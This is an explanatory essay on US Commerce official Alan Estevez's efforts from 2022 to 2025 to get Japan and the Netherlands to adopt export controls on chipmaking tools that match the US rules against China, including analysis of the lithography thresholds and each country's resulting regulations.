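# Alan Estevez's diplomacy to align Japan and the Netherlands with US chip-tool controls

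## The US rules of October 2022 and why they depended on Japan and the Netherlands

Computer chip factories, called fabs, run on a small number of extremely complicated machines known as semiconductor manufacturing equipment, or chip tools. Companies in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands build most of the advanced ones. On 7 October 2022, the United States restricted sales of chip tools to China, when neither Japan nor the Netherlands had matching rules. American officials then spent more than two years trying to get both governments to adopt similar rules.

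Alan Estevez, one of those officials, ran the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) from April 2022 to January 2025. BIS is the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls. He had spent 36 years at the Defense Department (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022), including in senior logistics and weapons-buying posts. Three weeks after the rules came out, he told a Washington think-tank audience, "I'm not an export control lawyer" (CNAS, *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez*, 2022).

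### What the rules restricted

The Bureau of Industry and Security said in the legal text, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), that it wanted to slow China's military modernisation and its military and surveillance uses of AI by limiting access to advanced chips and the means of making them. Part of the document covers the chips themselves, and the part on making them starts from three thresholds.

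A Chinese fab counts as advanced under the rules if it makes any of these: logic chips (processors) at the 16/14-nanometre generation or below, or with transistors that rise out of the silicon instead of lying flat in it; DRAM, a computer's working memory, at 18 nanometres or below; or NAND, the storage memory in phones and drives, with 128 layers or more. The rules still allow older production, and Estevez mentioned chips for washing machines, at 28 nanometres and above.

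BIS then added a new entry, numbered 3B090, to its control list. It covers eleven types of machine, all used for deposition, which means laying very thin films on a silicon wafer. Most of the films are cobalt or tungsten, the metals that wire transistors together. The entry includes any equipment that deposits cobalt by electroplating, and machines that can fill a hole less than 40 nanometres wide, and more than five times as deep as it is wide, without leaving a gap in the metal. This is a list-based control, meaning that the licence requirement attaches to the type of machine, so sending any of these to China requires a licence, whoever the buyer is. For Chinese-owned buyers, BIS applies a presumption of denial, a policy of refusing applications unless there is a strong reason to approve them. It reviews applications case by case for fabs in China whose owners are headquartered in the United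 States or in certain friendly countries.

Estevez told the CNAS audience that only American companies made these "11 or so tools". The list therefore seems to reflect American monopolies more than the needs of an advanced fab. It does not include lithography, the printing of circuit patterns on the wafer with light, which no advanced fab can work without.

An end-use control depends instead on what the buyer will do with an item. BIS required a licence for any item subject to its regulations if the seller knew it would be used to make chips at an advanced fab in China. This covered ordinary etching machines, spare parts and software, whether or not they were on the new list. A seller who could not tell whether a Chinese fab was advanced still needed a licence for chipmaking equipment, materials, software and know-how on the control list. *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export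 Controls Deal*, a CSIS analysis by Gregory Allen and Emily Benson, illustrates the difference with SMIC, China's most advanced maker of logic chips. SMIC's 14-nanometre plants could buy neither the eleven listed tools nor ordinary ones, while its 28-nanometre plants could still buy the ordinary ones. The control's weakness is that both kinds of plant use the same ordinary machines, so it depends on the seller knowing where each machine ends up.

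BIS forecast only about 50 extra licence applications a year from the list and 25 from the end-use controls on chipmaking, compared with 1,600 for advanced chips and computers. Figures as low as 50 and 25 fit a ban better than a licensing system. Estevez said, in effect, that companies do not apply for licences they know BIS will refuse.

China could respond by building its own tools, so BIS also restricted parts. A seller needs a licence for any item subject to US regulations that it knows will be used to develop or produce chip tools, or their components, in China. This control has no 16/14-nanometre threshold. The categories it cites include lithography equipment that prints features of just under 2.5 micrometres, a capability that is decades out of date. The US government was willing to let Chinese fabs keep making older chips, but it did not want American parts in Chinese-built tools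 of almost any generation.

The remaining control applies to people. Since 12 October 2022 a "US person", which includes citizens, permanent residents and American companies, has needed a licence to ship an item to an advanced fab in China, arrange the shipment or service the item there. This control covers goods that US regulations otherwise miss. Servicing means repair, calibration, spare parts and software updates for machines already installed at a customer's factory, and chip tools need it regularly. Estevez explained that he wanted no American calibrating a tool on those lines, though he was not after "the billing clerk". Together with the end-use control on parts and software, the ban in effect ended servicing by US firms at Chinese-owned advanced fabs within days. It also covered American engineers employed by Dutch or Japanese toolmakers, but not their Dutch or Japanese colleagues.

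### Foreign-made goods

That last gap exists in export controls generally. They apply to a country's own companies, citizens and goods, and a machine that Dutch engineers build in the Netherlands is not obviously any of these for the United States.

Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States claims control over certain goods made abroad with US technology or software. The product must derive from specified US technology or software, either directly or because the plant that made it, or a major piece of that plant, does. It must also be going to a destination, use or buyer that BIS has named. Suppose a Chinese company designs an AI chip and orders it from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. The sale needs an American licence, even if no American handles the chip, because TSMC's fab contains tools that derive from US technology and the chip is bound for China. The Trump administration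 had already used the rule to cut off chips to the telecoms company Huawei, as Fischer recounts in *Silicon Curtain* (2023).

In October 2022 BIS wrote new versions of the rule for three situations. One covers advanced chips and the computers that contain them. Another covers goods for Chinese supercomputers. The third covers goods for 28 Chinese organisations on the Entity List, the US list of named organisations to which exports need a licence; these were mostly supercomputing centres, universities, and AI and chip-design companies, and SMIC was not among them. BIS wrote no version for chip tools on their way to an advanced fab. (The preamble does describe the chip version in wider terms, which would have caught items used in making chips. The binding text has no such clause.)

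The allies' toolmakers could therefore keep selling to China. The largest of them, the Dutch company ASML, which dominates lithography, stated that as a European firm "with limited US technology in our systems" it could keep shipping everything except its newest type of machine. The research firm SemiAnalysis quoted this statement in *The Gaps In The New China Lithography Restrictions* and pointed out that Cymer, an American subsidiary in San Diego, engineers ASML's light sources. It argued that Washington could have made ASML comply but chose diplomacy instead.

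### Who makes which machines

American toolmakers are strong in most steps of chipmaking. SemiAnalysis put their share at more than half in deposition, etching (removing material from the wafer), process control (measuring and inspecting the result), polishing and ion implantation. The three biggest are Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. Foreign rivals include Tokyo Electron in Japan, which sells deposition and etching machines, and ASM International, a Dutch firm separate from ASML, which sells deposition machines.

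In lithography, by contrast, Dutch and Japanese firms together held more than 99 percent of the world market in 2019 for steppers and scanners, the machines that project the pattern onto the wafer, according to CSIS. Only ASML makes the newest kind, which uses extreme ultraviolet light (EUV). The previous generation, immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV), uses a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. ASML and Nikon make immersion machines, and Canon makes older types. Japan also leads in the equipment that coats wafers with light-sensitive chemicals and develops them after exposure, and its companies make most of the world's supply of those chemicals.

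CSIS derived two American aims from this map. The first was to prevent backfilling, in which foreign suppliers take sales that another country's controls have closed to its own firms. For the eleven listed tools, this was not an immediate danger. Japanese and Dutch companies had stayed out of those niches because entering them would have cost billions of dollars in research, perhaps tens of billions, for a small share of a market that American firms already held. The US rules made entry more attractive by removing American competition in China. Estevez conceded that ASML or Tokyo Electron could develop such tools over time, and said he expected to have a multilateral deal before they did. Allen and Benson estimated that China alone would need decades to replace the missing American equipment, but that Dutch or Japanese help could get its production running again in as little as a year or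 two. These are judgements, and the second is a little hard to reconcile with the research costs they describe. It is hard to dispute, though, that such help would speed China's recovery, or that backfilling would have the effects they feared. American firms would lose revenue and foreign competitors would grow stronger on it, while China's military technology would be barely affected.

The danger was much more immediate for the ordinary machines under the end-use control. US companies held a majority of that market but not a monopoly, so a Chinese advanced fab that could no longer buy an American etching machine could immediately ask Tokyo Electron for one. Applied Materials, Lam and KLA complained about losing sales in this way.

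The other aim was to restrict advanced lithography. US firms did not sell such machines, so Washington had none to withhold. CSIS judged the Dutch and Japanese chokepoints to be even stronger than the American ones. The question of EUV exports to China was largely settled, since the Dutch government had stopped licensing them in 2019 after pressure from the Trump administration. That left immersion DUV, the generation before EUV, which can make considerably more advanced chips than its position suggests.

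The smallest feature that a lithography machine can print in one exposure is k₁ × λ / NA, where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) expresses how much light the lens collects, and k₁ reflects how hard the fab is pushing its process. A lower k₁ is harder to achieve, and the physical limit is 0.25. Fabs can make smaller features by patterning in several passes. Quadruple patterning packs lines four times as densely as the machine prints them. TSMC's 5-nanometre process needs metal lines that repeat every 28 nanometres, so with quadruple patterning the machine has to print lines that repeat every 112 nanometres, each about 56 nanometres wide. An immersion machine has a wavelength of 193 nanometres and an NA of 1.35, so printing those lines requires a k₁ of 0.39, well above the limit. SemiAnalysis concluded from this that China could reach 5 nanometres without EUV, at a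 higher cost, and noted that TSMC and SMIC had both already made 7-nanometre chips without it.

Analysts disagreed about which older machines still mattered. SemiAnalysis wanted to extend the restrictions to "dry" DUV machines, which lack the water used in immersion machines, and even to some that use longer-wavelength light. It argued that doubling lithography costs would raise the price of a 14-nanometre wafer by only about 19 percent, which Chinese subsidies could absorb. CSIS thought it extremely difficult to make competitive advanced chips on old equipment alone, and expected immersion machines to be the cutoff. Cost matters less than CSIS suggested to a government that cares more about weapons than profit, but the problems with yield and volume are real.

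SemiAnalysis counted more than a hundred DUV machines already at SMIC, so new sales were only part of the supply. It estimated that these machines could produce well over 100,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres if SMIC used them all for that, but this is an upper limit because SMIC would have to abandon much of its older business. The machines need regular parts and servicing from ASML, Nikon or Canon, and the US ban on servicing did not apply to those firms' own engineers unless they were US persons.

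### Why the allies could not simply extend the existing list

Governments usually coordinate such controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, set up in 1996 after the Cold War committee that had kept Western technology from the Soviet bloc was dissolved. Its members agree on a common list of sensitive goods, and each applies it through its own law. The European Union copies the list's lithography entry in the European Commission's *Corrigendum to Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/1* (2022). The entry covers machines that use a light source with a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres or can print features of 45 nanometres or less.

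EUV easily meets the first test. Immersion DUV narrowly misses it because its light has a wavelength of exactly 193 nanometres. It also misses the second test, because the list calculates feature size using the formula above with k₁ fixed at 0.35. For an immersion machine, that gives 193 × 0.35 / 1.35, or about 50 nanometres. The calculation is for a single exposure and leaves out multiple patterning, the technique that makes these machines useful for advanced chips.

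Amending the entry would have been the orderly solution. But Wassenaar's members, which include Russia, take every decision by consensus, according to the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. By October 2022 Russia was at war in Ukraine and under Western technology controls, and CSIS reported that Moscow had made clear it would veto any changes. In January 2024 the United States and the European Union were still discussing how to proceed without Russia, as CSIS noted in *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*. To act sooner, Japan and the Netherlands would each have to go beyond the agreed list under their own law and deal with China's objections. Both did so in 2023, after an unpublished understanding with Washington that January.

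## Estevez's case for negotiated alignment, 2022 to 2025

Estevez made his case for negotiation mostly in answers to questions at public events between October 2022 and January 2025. He argued that a control achieves little if the buyer can get the same product elsewhere. If he stopped an American firm from shipping something available all over the world, he told CNAS in October 2022, "I'm really not doing anything". The United States therefore needed Japan and the Netherlands to cooperate, and Estevez thought it should persuade rather than force them.

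### Acting first

Martijn Rasser, who chaired the CNAS event, asked why Washington had not waited for the Dutch and Japanese to join. Estevez replied that the rule was very complex, that it was finished, and that the timing "just worked out". He added that allied governments had kept telling American officials to make sure the United States had "skin in the game", meaning that it should accept costs for its own companies before asking others to do the same. He called the October rules a "down payment" on that, and said the allies had known that the rules were coming and that Washington expected them to follow.

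He also said he wanted allies to put the same controls on tools designed to make logic chips at 14 nanometres and below, and on tools for memory chips past the American thresholds. He admitted that a fab could push an older tool beyond its design by using it over and over on the same wafer, but he did not think this would work at scale. He expected a deal "in the near term" and said he had a deadline in mind, but would not name it. He thought he had time because no foreign company yet made the eleven listed tools.

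Bloomberg reporter Debby Wu asked Estevez why the allies would agree to the controls. Lam Research was expecting a large fall in its Chinese sales, and Washington was asking Japan and the Netherlands to accept similar damage without compensation. Estevez offered none, but replied that China's military build-up and human rights abuses threatened the allies too, and that the United States would share what it knew about the threat. This is the core of his case, and I think its weakest part is that a government can agree that China is dangerous and still doubt that blocking a particular machine is worth the lost sale.

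In answer to a question from Emily Kilcrease of CNAS, Estevez said allies could get an exemption from the foreign direct product rule like the one Washington had given to countries with similar controls on Russia. An exemption would have done little for toolmakers at the time, since the rule did not yet cover chip tools. The offer mattered more as a sign of what would happen if BIS later extended the rule to them. Estevez said he wanted to use the rule judiciously and that the United States did not go into talks with allies "in a coercive manner".

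Estevez made his best argument when asked whether the rule would encourage foreign companies to design American parts out of their products. He said that BIS makes agreements with countries, not companies. If the only control on a machine is American and depends on the American technology inside it, ASML has a reason to remove that technology. Doing so would not free ASML from a Dutch licence requirement, so a negotiated control lasts longer than an imposed one, provided that the ally writes it into its own rules.

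Clete Willems, a former deputy director of the National Economic Council in the Trump White House, said it "remains unclear" why the administration had not coordinated the rule with allies at the start (Willems 2023, *Willems testifies to the House Financial Services Committee*). Dutch and Japanese companies had responded by suggesting that the American controls would help their business in China, while American companies had forecast heavy losses, up to $2.5 billion in Lam's case. Willems thought that acting first had invited backfilling by foreign companies, and that BIS was supposed to coordinate with allies under the law governing export controls.

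The two accounts are compatible because warning an ally about a rule is different from agreeing on it. Estevez's point about the eleven tools answers Willems only on those tools, not on the ordinary machines that Tokyo Electron could keep selling to advanced fabs. But if the allies really had refused to move until Washington made a sacrifice, waiting would have produced no controls at all. An understanding followed in just under four months, so acting first at least did not prevent one.

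### The understanding of January 2023

The talks ended in Washington on 27 January 2023. The American officials involved included Estevez; Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser; Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary; and Thea Kendler, who ran export administration under Estevez at BIS. Estevez had told CNAS in October 2022 that they were all working on it. Even very senior officials dealt with small details. In CSIS's *Reflecting on the Commerce Department's Role in Protecting Critical Technology*, the transcript of a January 2025 event that its page misdates to 2024, he recalled spending a Sunday afternoon on the phone with Sullivan and Raimondo about the parameters of an export rule.

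The three governments did not publish a text of what they had agreed. News reports at the time said the Netherlands would stop ASML from selling at least some immersion DUV machines to China, and Japan would set similar limits for Nikon. Some officials told CSIS that "understanding" was a better word than "deal", because the governments still had to work out some of the details. Each government also had to write its own rule under its own law. Without a published text, nobody outside the talks could check whether the resulting rules matched what the negotiators had agreed.

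Estevez publicly explained the secrecy by saying that the conversations were sensitive. He did not elaborate, but a remark from October suggests one reason. He said that some allied governments liked the United States to be "the bad guy" because it gave them an out. A joint document would have shown Japan and the Netherlands signing up to an American measure against China. With separate national rules, they could present the decision as their own.

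Willems testified eleven days after the talks ended. He welcomed the news but warned that it might be a "Pyrrhic victory", since he did not know whether the allies would copy three features of the American rules. Without controls on people, Chinese firms could hire Dutch and Japanese engineers. The allies' lists would fall behind as fabs changed their tools unless they also adopted a broad end-use control, and Chinese buyers could get the machines through third countries if re-export was not limited. He added that Chinese toolmakers could still buy critical components from Asian and European firms. He thought that only controls equal to the US rules would make competition fair or meet Washington's security aims.

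Estevez publicly predicted the understanding and took part in it, but his own contribution is hard to judge because the public record does not show who proposed which terms or won which concessions. Sullivan and Raimondo both outranked him. His role is much clearer in 2024, when he put the American requests to the allies himself.

### Congress and Japan, 2023

On 28 February 2023, a month after the talks, Estevez appeared before the House Committee on Foreign Affairs at the hearing *Combating the Generational Challenge of CCP Aggression* (2023). The chairman, Michael McCaul, said he looked forward to details of the work with the Dutch and Japanese. When Kathy Manning, a Democrat from North Carolina, asked what was in the recent deals with the two countries, Estevez answered that multilateral controls were critically important and that anything more would need a closed hearing.

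Greg Stanton of Arizona asked more generally which countries the United States was working with. Estevez said BIS generally consults other governments on any control unless the United States is the only maker of the equipment. He again declined to discuss chip tools and instead cited Russia, against which 38 countries had adopted similar controls after the invasion of Ukraine.

The comparison with Russia makes allied alignment look easier than it is. Estevez conceded as much a year later in *Keynote Remarks BIS Update Conference 2024* (2024), where he said that allies need a shared view of the threat before they will act together. Putin's invasion had made that view easy to reach. It was harder to reach on new technologies, especially those with mainly commercial uses, and most chips made with ASML machines go into commercial products.

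One of his other answers to the committee was misleading. Aumua Amata Radewagen, the delegate for American Samoa, asked why BIS let American technology go to SMIC at all. Estevez replied that BIS was withholding the most advanced capabilities, so SMIC "cannot make semiconductors below 14 nanometers". But SMIC had already made 7-nanometre chips using immersion DUV machines. The American controls could not take those machines away or stop ASML from selling more of them. Estevez's claim therefore depended on the subject he would discuss only in private.

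Daniel Kritenbrink, the State Department's senior official for East Asia, shared Estevez's preference for persuasion. Andy Kim of New Jersey asked him whether it would help to push partners in the region to choose between the United States and China. Kritenbrink said that Washington generally did not try to force countries to choose, and that most of them already understood the threat and wanted to know how to work with the United States on it.

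By the time Estevez spoke at the Mount Fuji Dialogue in Japan on 21 October 2023, both allies had written their rules. In the speech, *Remarks as Prepared for Delivery by Under Secretary Estevez* (2023), he called Japan one of America's most important allies in controlling advanced technology. He described the American approach as a "small yard" with a "high fence", meaning tight restrictions on the few technologies that matter most. He also said that BIS had updated its own chip rules earlier that week and was considering doing so every year.

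Annual updates make sense for the United States because Chinese firms adapt and the technology changes, but they are awkward for a negotiated system. Each time Washington updated its controls, the Dutch and Japanese rules would fall behind again, and American officials would have to ask both governments for more.

### The requests of 2024

Estevez later told CSIS how China had adapted. Chinese companies could not buy EUV machines or the best DUV machines, and some of their fabs were under specific controls, so they set up other fabs and relied on multi-patterning, the repeated passes he had mentioned in 2022. The poor yields would have ruined an ordinary business, but a subsidised company could still make a lot of chips that way. "The adversary has a vote", he said. He was explaining the American rule of December 2024, but his account also helps to explain what he asked of the allies that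 year, because China could still use the machines it already had and set up fabs that the existing controls did not cover.

The first request was about servicing chip-making tools, which US persons could no longer do at advanced Chinese fabs. The Dutch and Japanese rules did not restrict firms from servicing tools that Chinese customers had already bought, according to the South China Morning Post's *US urges allies to ban companies from servicing key chip-making tools*. On 27 March 2024, Estevez told reporters that the United States was pressing its allies to stop companies from servicing "key components".

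Export Compliance Daily's *US Pushing Allies to Stop Servicing Advanced Chip Tools in China* describes that press conference. Estevez wanted the limits on servicing to cover work under contracts that predated the October 2023 US update. This was a lot to ask, because stopping servicing may prevent a company from doing work it has already promised, whereas refusing a licence for a new machine prevents a sale. A reporter asked whether the Netherlands and other countries had the legal authority to do this. Estevez said only that the governments were working through what the law allowed and what they could enforce.

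In one respect, Estevez was asking the allies for less than the United States had done itself. He wanted to restrict the more complicated servicing work and the "more serious parts", and he invited reporters to guess which parts those were. He saw "no point" in restricting routine servicing that Chinese companies could do on their own. The American ban on US persons had made no such distinction. Willems had said that nothing short of parity would do, but Estevez was now looking for the restrictions that would hurt China most and that the allies might accept. He said he expected to succeed, but added that he always expects to in talks with allies.

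On 8 April he took the request to the Dutch government and ASML. The Next Web's *US-China chip war further entangles Dutch semiconductor giant ASML* (2024) cited estimates that maintenance brought in about 20 percent of ASML's revenue. That would be roughly €5.5 billion of its €27.6 billion turnover the year before. The American request concerned only some of the maintenance in one country, so the direct loss would have been much smaller than this worldwide figure. The Dutch government had another worry, as it was trying to keep ASML from moving operations abroad. Including ASML in the talks was consistent with Estevez's position in 2022 that BIS makes its agreements with governments but needs to talk to companies to understand their business.

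In June he visited The Hague and then Tokyo with a request about specific Chinese chip factories. News reports said that the United States wanted to add 11 of them to a restricted list of five. Such a list is simple to apply because the seller only has to check the buyer's name, not what the factory makes. It would also cover ordinary machines that were not on the Dutch or Japanese control lists, if the buyer was a named factory.

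By Estevez's own standards, a list of 16 factories was second best. He had told the BIS conference in March that country-wide controls based on technology were more durable and effective than a focus on particular organisations. Willems had made the same criticism in 2023, saying that controls on named companies let China shift production to others. The list would likewise not cover any factory China opened later. It may still have been the most useful request if the allies were unwilling to adopt a broad end-use control.

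The June talks also covered high-bandwidth memory, according to the same reports. This memory consists of stacked DRAM chips placed next to an AI processor to supply it with data quickly. With slower memory, a fast processor spends much of its time waiting. Chinese companies were trying to make their own high-bandwidth memory, and the factories that make the underlying DRAM chips use Dutch and Japanese machines. The request therefore covered memory, the other main component of an AI system, as well as SMIC's logic chips.

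### The argument against compulsion

In July 2024 Washington threatened to use the foreign direct product rule on the allies' toolmakers. Estevez was still arguing against its casual use six months later. At the CSIS event on 14 January 2025, the moderator, Gregory Allen, read out a question from Demetri Sevastopulo of the *Financial Times* about what the Trump administration should try with allies that had not been possible before. Estevez advised continuing the same work. He said that allied interests do not always align, but that when he described the military risks of AI to other governments, they agreed that they needed protection too and then decided for themselves how far they were willing to go.

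Estevez called the foreign direct product rule a great tool, but said that using it "willy-nilly" was a poor way to balance interests. He said that imposing it on a country that hosts American forces and is probably at risk of missile attack "may not be the best use of that tool" if the United States could negotiate an agreement instead. He did not name the country, but Japan fits best, since it hosts tens of thousands of American troops within range of Chinese and North Korean missiles. The argument is weaker for the Netherlands, which has far fewer American troops and is a long way from any war over Taiwan, though it is home to ASML, the company whose machines mattered most.

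Allen suggested a harder bargain. He described COCOM, the Cold War predecessor of the Wassenaar Arrangement, as the economic side of NATO, in which countries that wanted American protection had to align with American export controls. He asked how security guarantees and export controls should relate now. Estevez thought COCOM was a bad precedent because the Soviet economy had been largely separate from Western ones, while China's is closely tied to those of the United States and its allies. He also said that the United States itself needed its alliances, because fighting a serious war alone would be very difficult. If that is right, threatening to withdraw protection over chip tools would risk alliances that are more valuable than the controls.

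He again cited Russia as evidence that allies would accept economic losses without such threats. European countries had traded much more with Russia than the United States had, and the controls hurt them more, but they adopted the controls willingly. This shows that allies will accept losses from controls when they feel in danger, but it is weaker evidence that the Dutch would do the same over China, which had not invaded a country in Europe.

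Estevez never ruled out compulsion. He objected to it in cases where the United States "can negotiate an agreement", but he did not say how long American officials should keep trying to reach one, or how far an agreement could fall short of the American rules and still be worth having.

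## The rules Japan and the Netherlands wrote, and their reasons

After the January 2023 talks, Japan and the Netherlands each wrote a list of machines that exporters need a licence to send abroad. Neither list mentions China. A minister in each country could extend the existing controls by order, without a new law, and both orders were in force by September.

### Japan's 23 types of machine

Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) published a draft of its export-control order on 31 March 2023 and issued the final text on 23 May, which took effect on 23 July. The order raised the number of controlled categories of chipmaking equipment from 10 to 33, according to *Japan Tightens Export Regulations on Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (Nakagawa, Matsumto and Zhang, 2023), a law-firm newsletter that lists the new categories. *Export controls on items for the manufacturing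 of semiconductors* (IEA, 2024) sorts the 23 additions by process: eleven for deposition, four for lithography, three each for etching and cleaning, one for heat treatment and one for inspection.

Most of the entries are narrow. One covers wet etching machines that remove silicon germanium at least 100 times as readily as silicon, which fabs need to make the stacked silicon sheets in the newest transistors. Another covers machines that can cut holes into insulating material less than 100 nanometres wide and more than 30 times as deep as they are wide, if the machines also meet further conditions. Several entries cover EUV-related items, including machines that coat wafers with EUV-sensitive chemicals. Chinese fabs had no EUV scanners to use them with, so these entries mainly make it harder for China to develop its own EUV production.

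METI's entry for scanners covers immersion DUV machines, which the Wassenaar list does not. METI kept Wassenaar's limit of 45 nanometres but lowered k₁ in the feature-size formula from 0.35 to 0.25. For an immersion machine with a numerical aperture of 1.35, the formula then gives 193 × 0.25 / 1.35, or about 36 nanometres, instead of about 50. A 193-nanometre machine is now controlled if its numerical aperture is above about 1.07. A lens working in air cannot exceed 1, so in practice the entry excludes dry machines.

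The licence requirement applies to every destination, but the procedure varies. Japanese exporters normally need a separate licence for each shipment, unless METI grants them a "bulk" licence covering many. The more generous bulk licences are available for 42 countries and regions, including the United States, South Korea and Taiwan. For China, Nakagawa and colleagues explain, the only bulk licence covers repeated sales to one established customer, and any other sale needs its own approval. A company can therefore sell a listed deposition machine to TSMC under a standing licence, while METI examines the sale of the same machine to SMIC. The headline of Jiji Press' *半導体規制、7月23日施行 対中輸出を念頭* (2023) described the rules as made with exports to China in mind.

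METI's announcement mentioned neither China nor the United States. In a statement quoted in the BBC's *US-China chip war*, the ministry said Japan was "fulfilling our responsibility as a technological nation" to contribute to peace. The trade minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, denied having coordinated the move with the American measures. According to *半導体製造装置 23品目の貨物等省令追加に関する省令改正案の概要* (2023), a summary of the draft rules by the Japanese trade-control body CISTEC, he wanted to keep advanced chips out of military use and supplement the Wassenaar list, and had taken other countries' controls into account.

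That last reason is hard to reconcile with the denial. CISTEC noticed a similar problem in its formal comments on the draft, *貨物等省令一部改正による半導体製造装置の２３管理品目追加に関する意見* (2023). It understood the measure as a first step in cooperation among like-minded countries and was puzzled that the minister presented it as something Japan had found necessary for itself.

CISTEC did approve of Japan's choice of a list-based control, which it thought clearer and less burdensome for exporters than an American-style end-use control. It was also glad that METI had kept to a few chokepoints. This is a reasonable case from the exporter's side, but it does not address the ordinary machines that an advanced fab also needs.

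### The Dutch letter and regulation

The Dutch cabinet had already adopted a framework for judging exports of chip technology in December 2020. It aimed to keep Dutch goods out of unwanted uses, such as military ones, to avoid unwanted strategic dependence, and to preserve Dutch technological leadership. The trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, described the framework to the lower house of parliament in a letter of 1 December 2022, Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking* (2022). She called the American rules of October 2022 unilateral. Her main concern at that point was to clarify what they meant for Dutch companies, which were affected through their American subsidiaries and staff.

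Three months later, on 8 March 2023, she announced controls of her own in a letter, Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking* (2023). The government would require licences for the most advanced immersion DUV machines and some deposition equipment. It would also propose the controls to Wassenaar, but she thought agreement there unlikely. She called the choice of machines "surgical" and said it was meant to avoid needless disruption to supply chains and to take account of fair competition between countries.

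Under EU law, a member state may add goods to the common European control list only for reasons of public security or human rights. Protecting ASML's lead could be one of the cabinet's aims in judging a licence application, but it could not be the legal ground for requiring a licence. The government therefore justified its regulation, the *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders*, on security grounds. The regulation was published in the Staatscourant, the government gazette, on 30 June 2023 and took effect on 1 September. Its explanatory note states that the chips these machines make can contribute to advanced weapons, and that the government needs to check beforehand who will use a machine and for what.

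The regulation covers lithography machines, three types of deposition equipment, the thin protective membranes (pellicles) used with EUV masks, and the machines that make those membranes. It also covers specially designed parts, software and technology for all of these. The government expected 24 licence applications at the start and about 20 a year afterwards.

For scanners, the Dutch used the same formula as Japan, with k₁ at 0.25, but controlled a machine only if its overlay was also 1.50 nanometres or less. Overlay is the error in placing a new pattern on top of an existing one, and it matters a great deal in multiple patterning because the separate exposures have to line up. The regulation therefore covered ASML's NXT:2000i and later immersion models but not the older NXT:1970i and 1980i, which can print equally fine lines but align them less accurately. Japan's entry has no overlay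 condition, so on paper Japan controlled more immersion machines than the Netherlands did, even though ASML, which dominates the market, is Dutch.

### Neutral wording, trade and retaliation

Derk Jan Eppink, a member of the Dutch parliament, asked in writing why the March letter had not named China and whether a clear line would work better than judging each case. The minister, Schreinemacher, answered that Dutch export policy does not single out countries. She added that the risk of misuse also differs between sales to the same country, so the government weighs each application separately (Eppink and Schreinemacher, 2023, *Vragen van het lid Eppink (JA21)*).

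The main legal difference from the American end-use control is that in the Netherlands and Japan, a machine's specifications determine whether a seller needs a licence, and the buyer's activity matters only once someone has applied. Dutch officials can then approve a harmless sale or refuse a dangerous one, but they have no reason to look at a machine that is not on the list.

Trade with China gave both governments a reason for caution. After China's ambassador warned the Dutch cabinet in March 2023, Schreinemacher told parliament in *Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking* (2023) that Dutch trade with China had been worth €73 billion in 2021 and that the Chinese market would remain an important source of income for Dutch firms. She was discussing the planned controls with other governments, including China's. In Japan, a reporter at METI's *Press Conference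 by Minister Nishimura (Excerpt)* (2023) reminded Nishimura that China was the largest overseas market for Japanese chip tools, at 33 percent of sales in fiscal 2021.

ASML's *Statement regarding additional export controls* (2023), issued on the day of the March letter, forecast no material effect from the first Dutch rules. Chinese retaliation was harder to predict than the direct loss. Export Compliance Daily's *China Takes Issue With Japan's Semiconductor Export Controls* (2023) reported that China's commerce ministry had urged Japan to drop its controls immediately and called them an abuse that departed from international trade rules. By the time Japan's controls took effect, Beijing had announced curbs on exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chipmaking. Nordot described these curbs as apparent retaliation for the American restrictions.

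Fear of retaliation is a plausible reason for leaving China out of the text, though neither government gave it. At an April press conference on G7 cooperation, Japan's trade minister said that economic coercion was difficult for any country to deal with alone (METI). A rule that applies to everyone also gives China less room to complain of discrimination, even if it is widely understood to be about China.

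The neutral, product-based rules also omit the American controls on people and named companies. The Dutch regulation applies to products, not firms, as a later trade minister, Reinette Klever, told parliament in Kamminga, Martens-America and Klever (2024), *Vragen van de leden Kamminga en Martens-America (beiden VVD)*. It restricts exports from the Netherlands, so it does not stop a Dutch engineer from taking a job at a Chinese fab, although the engineer would need a licence to take controlled technology along. Japan's order likewise controls machines and technology and has no counterpart to the US-persons rule. Willems had warned of this gap in February 2023.

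### The Dutch extensions of 2024 and 2025

On 7 September 2024, Klever extended the Dutch list to immersion machines with an overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nanometres. The amendment, Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024), gives the reason that these machines too could be relevant to making advanced chips with military uses. "I've made this decision for reasons of security," Klever said in the Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024).

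ASML already needed an American licence to ship the two machines, the NXT:1970i and 1980i, to advanced Chinese fabs. The United States had claimed control over them in its October 2023 update because they contain American parts, but that claim lapses if the exporting country has its own control. ASML (2024) announced that it would now apply to The Hague instead of Washington, and welcomed the change as a way of harmonising licences.

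For sales to advanced fabs, the extension mostly moved the licensing decision from Washington to The Hague. That mattered to the Dutch government, which wanted to decide for itself, and it is roughly what Estevez had argued for in 2022. The Dutch rule is also wider than the US one because it applies to every destination outside the EU.

In parliament, Laurens Dassen of the small pro-European party Volt did not accept the security reason. He argued that Chinese companies could make advanced chips on older ASML machines only by combining them with American etching technology, which American firms had been free to sell until October 2022. Meanwhile, Washington had been pressing the Dutch to stop selling EUV machines. In her reply, Klever declined to discuss talks with foreign partners and said that each country makes its own decision, but she did not address the point about etching (Dassen and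 Klever, 2024, *Vragen van het lid Dassen (Volt)*).

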